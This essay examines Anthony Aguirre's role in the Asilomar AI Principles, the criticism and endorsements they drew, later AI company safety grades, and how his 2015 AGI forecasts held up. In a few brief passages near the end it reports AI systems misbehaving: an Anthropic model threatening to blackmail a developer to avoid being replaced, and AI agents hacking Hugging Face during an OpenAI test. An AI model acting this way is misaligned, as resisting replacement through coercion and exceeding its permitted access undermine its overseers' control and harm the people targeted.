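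Principle 22 deals with AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Developers must subject these to "strict safety and control measures". The attendees did not call for a ban on such systems or describe the measures.

### Aguirre as a public explainer

Gizmodo's article has Aguirre's fullest comments on the principles from that time. He said FLI hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders", but also to draw on the developers, who really understood what was being built and where it might be going. He also explained principle 16, which says people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. His point was that people will hand over some decisions and should keep track of which ones. As an example, he described sitting in a traffic jam behind a mudslide for an hour while Google Maps kept showing a 48-minute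 trip. He finally ignored the app and took a roundabout route that saved him hours.

Gizmodo described openness between competing companies as unrealistic. Aguirre agreed that it was difficult, but saw a positive sign in the Partnership on AI, an industry group whose members might gain more from taking part than they lost by sharing information with competitors. He also noted that most of the major advances had so far come from a few powerful companies, such as Google, IBM and Facebook. A small number of companies might have found it easier to cooperate, but he did not foresee how many strong new competitors would appear.

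### Objections and replies

The 90 per cent agreement was among people FLI had invited, who did not necessarily represent AI researchers, let alone the public. In *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), Blue and Hogan argued that an invitation-only meeting of wealthy people and technology companies had claimed to speak for humanity while excluding those whom AI already harmed. Some of their evidence is wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number FLI lists, and they named Meredith Whittaker among the missing critics, although she is in the conference photograph. Kate Crawford, another critic of the industry, spoke on a panel. But the other five critics they named, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on FLI's list of attendees.

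FLI invited wider comment afterwards through moderated forums, which its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists, and anyone could sign the principles. This answers only part of the objection, because the text was already final and the public could only accept or reject it. Aguirre's argument that the process should draw on developers' knowledge is a good reason to invite developers, but it does not explain why other groups had so little influence on the draft.

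Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and attended the Puerto Rico conference, was not invited to Asilomar and refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he objected that principles 7 and 8 covered only two narrow cases: finding out why an AI system had caused harm, and explaining an AI system's part in court decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the ambiguous principles fairly. He cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of what companies can hide in secret software.

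The obvious objection to full disclosure is that it would teach criminals and hostile states how to build dangerous systems. Hibbard answered that data was a bigger barrier than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity. His case for disclosing a system's purpose is stronger than his case for disclosing how it works, since knowing the purpose would do little to help anyone copy the system.

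Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed the principles but was bothered by number 19. He said that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions, but that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming "very soon". He called this a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He argued that safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as possible, because if they are wrong they will only have over-prepared.

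Yampolskiy's argument works only if preparation takes little effort, and Weld's complaint was that it takes up attention. The list itself is a better answer to Weld, because only five of the 23 principles are in the longer-term group, while others cover privacy, prosperity and weapons. Aguirre also told Gizmodo that "No current AI system is going to 'go rogue'" and that concern should rise with AI's abilities. Blue and Hogan made a harsher version of Weld's objection, that talk of distant catastrophe protects companies from scrutiny of the harm they do now. They had a point about some of the wording. Principle 12, for example, gives people rights over data they generate but not over data others collect about them.

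The most serious weakness was the lack of enforcement. Gizmodo remarked that a developer could violate every principle and face no consequences. Lin replied that norms can shape behaviour without legal punishment, and pointed out that the United States had kept to the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without signing it. That example is weaker now, because the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Lin was less hopeful when he spoke to Conn, warning that if norms were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

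In 1976, by contrast, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations of the biologists' 1975 meeting into guidelines for the research it funded. About 140 people, most of them scientists, had attended that meeting. Biologists who needed the agency's grants had a strong reason to comply. No public funder had similar power over Google or Facebook, which paid for their own research. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, warned in 2008 that such self-governance would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Blue and Hogan quoted this warning against FLI.

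### Signatures and endorsements

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January 2017, according to CSER (2017). FLI counted over 3,800 signatories in August 2018, and named Hassabis, Bengio, Musk, Hawking and Russell among them. By 2023, 5,720 people had signed, of whom 1,797 were AI or robotics researchers. FLI's page still shows that total, so either nobody has signed since or FLI has stopped counting.

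California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018 through a resolution by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the list as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Aguirre called the endorsement "a historic step". The resolution did not require companies to do anything, and FLI acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

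In 2023, members proposed a resolution that staff of the California State Assembly called "virtually identical" to the earlier one. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was the last day of the legislative session. The final action in the bill history from CalMatters (2023) is a referral to a Senate committee in August 2023, so the resolution probably died there.

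The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles in 2019. They overlap with FLI's on safety, transparency, accountability, human rights and widely shared benefits, but many groups were drafting similar lists, so the overlap does not show that the OECD borrowed from Asilomar. The OECD's principles have no counterpart to FLI's on races between developers, self-improving systems or superintelligence.

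### Race avoidance and self-improvement in 2025 and 2026

The principles had no legal force, so their influence depends largely on how the signatories' companies behaved once the stakes were high. Hassabis still runs Google DeepMind, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and research leaders at OpenAI endorsed the principles. Amodei attended the conference while at OpenAI, but FLI did not list him among the prominent signatories in 2018, so his company, Anthropic, is useful mainly for comparison.

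Aguirre thought cooperation had broken down by 2025. He told Filan that the heads of the laboratories, who had once agreed with each other in one room, were now "bitter rivals", and that large companies without oversight were developing AGI in "a rather unsafe race dynamic". Musk and Hassabis had shared a panel on superintelligence at Asilomar, and Altman had spoken the next morning, but by 2026 Musk and Altman were opponents in court.

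The most systematic evidence on the companies' conduct comes from FLI itself, which publishes a regular index of their safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. They relied mostly on published policies and research, along with a survey that four companies, including xAI, did not answer. The table takes overall results from FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, and existential safety grades from FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A score of 4.0 is an A.

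| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | D |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | F | F |

The other five companies also failed on existential safety, the weakest category across the industry. The December 2025 results had been similar. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible. Three of the overall scores rose slightly in the year to July 2026, but FLI changed its indicators between editions, so small differences may mean little. Companies did best on sharing information, the only category in which none of the nine failed, although Gizmodo had dismissed such openness as a pipe dream.

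FLI is not a neutral judge, since it campaigns against the race to AGI and chose what to measure. The index also grades each company's own practices and does not directly test whether companies cooperate, which principle 5 requires. Still, the retreat from safety pledges that Axios reported is close to the corner-cutting that the principle was meant to prevent. When developers held back models in 2026, they were sometimes responding to outside pressure. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Neither case involved the kind of agreement between rivals that the Asilomar attendees had envisaged.

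Principle 22 is harder to test because companies can dispute whether its wording applies to them. A laboratory whose AI writes code and runs experiments for its next model can argue that it has not "designed" a system to improve itself, since people still direct the work. That distinction was becoming hard to defend by October 2026, when *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) made "AI is building AI" the first theme of its annual review of the industry. The reviewers for FLI's index credited companies with research into how models work internally, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and plans for a loss of control, but they gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, which makes it difficult to call the existing measures "strict".

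In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Under principle 22, their employers should already have had such controls in place.

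## What did Aguirre believe about AI risk, and how have those beliefs held up?

In January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico conference, Aguirre set out his view of AI in a short essay for Edge, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year. That year's question was "What do you think about machines that think?" In *The Odds On AI*, Aguirre (2015) answered that AGI was very unlikely to arrive soon, but would probably go badly if it did.

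### Evolution as a price tag

Aguirre used the term general-purpose AI for a system that can form abstract concepts from experience, reason and plan with them, and act on the results. Only evolution has produced an intelligence capable of technology, and it took millions of generations of creatures processing information and competing in an environment full of other evolved creatures. Aguirre suspected that this intelligence depends on many interacting levels of organisation, from parts smaller than a neuron up to the whole brain. If so, an equally effective artificial system might need nearly as much computation as evolution had used. That much computation would be out of reach "for many decades", even if computers kept improving exponentially, and researchers would still have to learn how to use it.

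He put the chance of AGI at about 1% within ten years and about 10% within thirty. In a parenthesis he explained that each figure was roughly the probability that his analysis was wrong, multiplied by a probability closer to what AI experts would give:

P(AGI) ≈ P(analysis wrong) × P(AGI according to experts)

If the evolution argument was right, the chance of AGI by 2045 was close to zero. If it was wrong, he had no special insight and deferred to the experts. He published neither factor, but suppose, for illustration, that he saw a 20% chance that he was wrong, and the experts gave AGI a 5% chance within ten years and 50% within thirty. Multiplying gives 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. The experts' figure can't exceed 100%, so he must have allowed at least a 10% chance of being wrong. He probably allowed a good deal more, since he described their numbers as only "somewhat higher"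 than his. An expert estimate of 30% within thirty years, for example, would imply a one-in-three chance that he was wrong.

His odds were low compared with what most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference expected. They guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to an early FLI explainer reposted by the news agency Pressenza, although some experts still guessed it was centuries away. Aguirre did not say when AGI would become more likely than not, but his two figures imply a chance of about 5% per decade between 2025 and 2045. At that rate, the total would not pass 50% until about 2170. He may well have expected the rate to rise as computing got cheaper, but it would have had to rise very steeply after 2045 to match the researchers' typical guess.

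### Scoring the forecasts

The ten-year window ended in January 2025. The Brier score, a standard way to grade a forecast, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if AGI does not arrive in time | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
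| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If AGI had not arrived by the deadline, Aguirre's 1% forecast earns an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But a 10% forecast would also have scored very well. Aguirre's forecast gave the outcome a 99% chance and the other would have given it 90%, so the result favours his by a factor of only 1.1. Even if the true chance had been 5%, AGI would have failed to appear 19 times out of 20. Aguirre made only one such forecast, and it would take about 60 with the same result to make a true rate of 5% look implausible.

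The score also depends on what counts as AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay published in March 2025, Aguirre (2025) wrote that "full" AGI did not yet exist. He defined it as AI that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks, on its own, at or above the level of top experts. But he labelled OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, as weak AGI. His 2015 definition was less demanding than full AGI, but it did include taking action. The 2024 models could reason with abstract concepts but were poor at carrying out long plans by themselves. In July 2025, he told Greenberg (2025) in *AI*, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, that developers had largely solved generality but not autonomy. The fairest verdict is therefore that the forecast was right, but only just. A judge who counted weak AGI would raise his score from 0.0001 to 0.98.

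The second forecast runs until January 2045 and already looks much too low. Aguirre reported in *Keep the Future Human* that forecasters with good records gave AGI, by some definition, a 25% chance within one to two years and 50% within two to five. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by AI company employees and now signed by 1,386 people, stated that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, but these employees were asking for the means to slow it down. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence, proposed 2040 as its target, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even that delay would end five years before Aguirre's forecast does, and superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI.

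If AGI arrives by 2045, Aguirre's 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81, and anyone who said 50% will have given the outcome five times the probability he did. His forecast could also succeed for reasons unrelated to evolution, if governments stop companies from building AGI, as he now wants.

### Where the evolution argument went wrong

Figures from Aguirre's 2025 essay help show how far off the argument was. Training models such as GPT-4 and Claude took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and he very roughly estimated that matching the speed of human text processing takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A whole training run therefore corresponds to about 30 to 3,000 years of one person's thinking.

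Evolution used far more computation. As an illustration, a million generations of a million animals, each living for a year with a brain that performed 10¹² operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10³¹ operations in total. That is at least 300,000 times as many as the training run. Even if developers have increased their training runs a hundredfold since then, evolution's total would still be at least 3,000 times as large.

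They avoided most of the computation by training their models on a large fraction of all the good text ever written, so the models could learn from what evolved minds had already worked out. Aguirre no longer thought that the abilities AI still lacked were the ones that required the most computation, though someone could still defend the 2015 argument that way. In 2015 he had listed concept abstraction among the things that would require "currently nonexistent systems". Ten years later he gave 80% odds that human-level abstraction would come from scaling up current techniques or combining them with others already known, and 95% odds for planning.

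The allowance for error was the best part of the original forecast. Without it, his argument would have led him to a figure near zero.

### What Metaculus was good for

Aguirre had a professional interest in questions like these. On his forecasting site, Metaculus, users give probabilities for future events, and the site combines them, taking into account how accurate each user has been in the past. When Filan asked in 2025 how much use Metaculus had been to FLI, Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little".

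Aguirre explained that once people have defined a question precisely, they rarely act differently if the answer is 80% rather than 70%. The valuable part is deciding what they need to know and turning it into a question with a clear answer. His own ten-year forecast illustrates this, since its score depends far more on what "AGI" means than on whether he said 1% or 10%. He did point out that the difference between 1% and 10% is huge for a decision, although people who don't think much about probabilities tend to overlook it. The difference also barely changes the Brier score if the event doesn't happen.

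There were exceptions. Metaculus put the odds of war in Ukraine higher than most people did, and Aguirre thought that some people had left the country because of the forecast. He also said that people in AI safety took notice when the site's date for AGI moved between 2030 and 2035. He told Greenberg that the site's use was limited because it had no system for turning predictions into decisions, and because many decisions need many detailed predictions quickly. He expected AI forecasters to provide those predictions soon.

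Metaculus may have been more useful to his campaigning than he judged. In *Keep the Future Human*, he cited it as part of his evidence that AGI was close.

### Would the first AGIs be "insane"?

Aguirre was far more confident about what AGI would be like than about when it would come. He gave a "rather high probability" that it would be "insane", especially if it arrived early. He reasoned that human minds had become fairly stable through ages of evolution in harsh environments, while the first AGIs would not have gone through any comparable testing. He expected researchers to cobble them together from separate components for vision, text, symbols and optimisation, and new systems for learning and decision-making. Many of these parts would be "rather opaque" deep learning systems, and he guessed that they would "just barely work together".

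Aguirre largely agreed with the common view that AGI would lead to superintelligence, but he thought instability might affect this in two ways. Progress might stall near the human level until somebody built a stable mind, or an unstable AGI might still be good enough at its work to improve itself. Neither possibility comforted him, because the resulting superintelligence could be very effective and still lack common sense.

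Aguirre was right that AI systems would be opaque. In 2025 he described the inside of a neural network as "an enormous set of inscrutable numbers". His prediction that general AI would be assembled from specialised parts was half right. Developers do connect models to search engines, programs and other models, but the generality came mostly from single large networks that learned to predict text.

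The models also turned out saner than he had expected. Developers had found a partial substitute for evolution's testing, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Aguirre told Greenberg that this had produced a "sweet spot" in which quite powerful systems did most of what people wanted most of the time. He feared that developers would soon move beyond that sweet spot, because almost everyone agreed that the method would not be enough for much stronger systems.

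FLI's own explainer had instead raised the concern that a very capable system might competently pursue the wrong goal, which the research agenda illustrates with the robot vacuum cleaner. Much of the troubling behaviour since then fits this account better than Aguirre's. Aguirre told Greenberg about an Anthropic model that threatened to blackmail a developer after learning of a plan to replace it. The threat was alarming but not irrational, given the incentive to avoid shutdown that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had described in 2015. Greenberg gave an example closer to insanity, in which two Anthropic models left to talk to each other for a long time ended up exchanging spiral symbols and remarks about eternity.

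By September 2026 Aguirre was saying that AI companies had "already lost control of their products". That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an OpenAI test. The incident was serious, but much less so than a permanent loss of human control would be.

### Why 99% was not enough

In 2015, Aguirre was frustrated to hear people say that they expected one outcome and so did not worry about another. He wrote that this is reasonable if the confidence is high and the other outcome is not too important, but that even 99% confidence is too low when the future existence of humanity is at stake. He compared the situation to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people had feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. He argued that nobody would have built it with a 1% chance of that, and that physicists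 had "extremely compelling arguments" that it would not happen. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 73 million deaths.

The comparison is persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof, but it has limits. Physicists could rely on well-tested theories and on the fact that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. Nobody has a comparable theory or natural record for AGI, so developers may be unable to meet the same standard. Waiting could also mean more deaths if AI could cure diseases, whereas delaying a collider would not have caused any.

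Aguirre's principle is also a reply to the most popular objection of the period, that worry was premature. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Aguirre had already accepted most of the premise. He was 99% sure that AGI would not arrive within ten years and 90% sure that it would not arrive within thirty, but he helped found FLI because he thought the remaining risk was too high. The later Asilomar principle on capability caution similarly warns against strong assumptions about what AI will never do.

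FLI's explainer answered more practically that safety research might take decades, so it was prudent to begin at once. For instance, if the research takes twenty years and clear signs of AGI appear only ten years before it arrives, scientists who wait for those signs will finish ten years late.

A better version of Ng's objection is that early research may be aimed at the wrong kind of system. FLI's first grants give this some support, since deep learning barely featured in them. But the mistake was avoidable, because Aguirre had written in his essay, before FLI invited applications, that early AGIs would probably contain opaque deep learning systems.

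### From safety research to a halt

In 2015 Aguirre hoped researchers would find compelling reasons not to worry about AGI, "and if not, let's make our own". He did not think anyone could or should stop "the development of AI generally", which he thought would do "a multitude of great things". In its explainer, FLI likewise proposed speeding up safety research rather than impeding AI.

By July 2018 he was less definite about the timing. When FLI announced its second grant round, Conn quoted him as saying that the breakthroughs needed for human-level machine intelligence "may take 50 years", but might take much less because of the talent and money now going into the problem. Fifty years is compatible with his 2015 odds, but his reasoning had changed. He had previously treated computation as the main obstacle, and now he thought investment might overcome the obstacles early.

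Aguirre's 2025 recollection that AGI had once seemed "clearly decades away" is therefore broadly accurate, but "clearly" is slightly too strong. Someone who gives a 10% chance of AGI within thirty years thinks it is only probably decades away.

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Aguirre told Filan that FLI had taken strong positions before, on nuclear and autonomous weapons, but none so directly opposed to what the major AI companies were doing. By 2025 he wanted AGI development paused until there was a much better system for managing its risks, and he wanted no one to build superintelligence without something like a proof of safety, which nobody could yet provide.

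Shorter timelines explain much of this change. In *Keep the Future Human* he wrote that expert estimates had fallen from decades or centuries to single-digit years, and that large companies had taken charge of a field once run by curious academics. He had also become more doubtful that research could solve the problem. In 2015 he worried that AGI would be badly made, but ten years later he thought that people could not control even a well-made superintelligence, and compared the task to "a fern controlling General Motors". One reason is that if an AI thinks a thousand times faster than its supervisor, an hour's wait for an answer is like six weeks to the AI, so it will either be almost useless or make most decisions alone. He thought a superintelligence might still treat people well without being under their control, as parents do with their children, but he did not think its designers could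 ensure that it would for long.

He had also come to believe that governments could stop AGI. His main proposal was a legal cap on the computation that companies may use to train and run AI, backed by strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Inspectors could keep track of the specialised chips because only a few firms make them. The proposal depends on a milder form of his old belief that general intelligence takes an enormous amount of computation. He conceded to Greenberg that more efficient algorithms would let developers do more with less computation, and that the proposal would require both the United States and China to conclude that superintelligence is uncontrollable. He rejected the claim that AGI is inevitable, arguing that people had turned away from eugenics and from engineering inheritable human genes. But AGI would be harder to give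 up, because neither of those offered companies a prize like the one he described in his essay, a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output.

The word "generally" in the 2015 essay matters because Aguirre has never called for an end to all AI. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he urged people to "build many other forms of AI", and he told Greenberg that he was a "super fan" of narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also did not rule out AGI forever. In the closing pages of *Keep the Future Human*, he left people the option of going further after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety, which is close to the standard he had taken from the Large Hadron Collider.

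Aguirre now worries about a wider range of dangers. He told Greenberg that his greatest fear had shifted from a rogue superintelligence toward AI used for simple goals, such as attention and revenue, at a speed that institutions could not match. His essay series *A Better Path for AI*, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, covers races for attention, emotional attachment and automation as well as superintelligence.

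In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Twelve days later, during the UN General Assembly, Aguirre welcomed calls for pacing in a *Statement* (2026), but he wanted governments to go much further. He urged every country to require licences both before companies develop AI systems and before they release them. He also wanted criminal liability for executives in cases of significant harm, loss of market access for companies that could not meet basic safety requirements, and an immediate halt to work on AI that improves itself.
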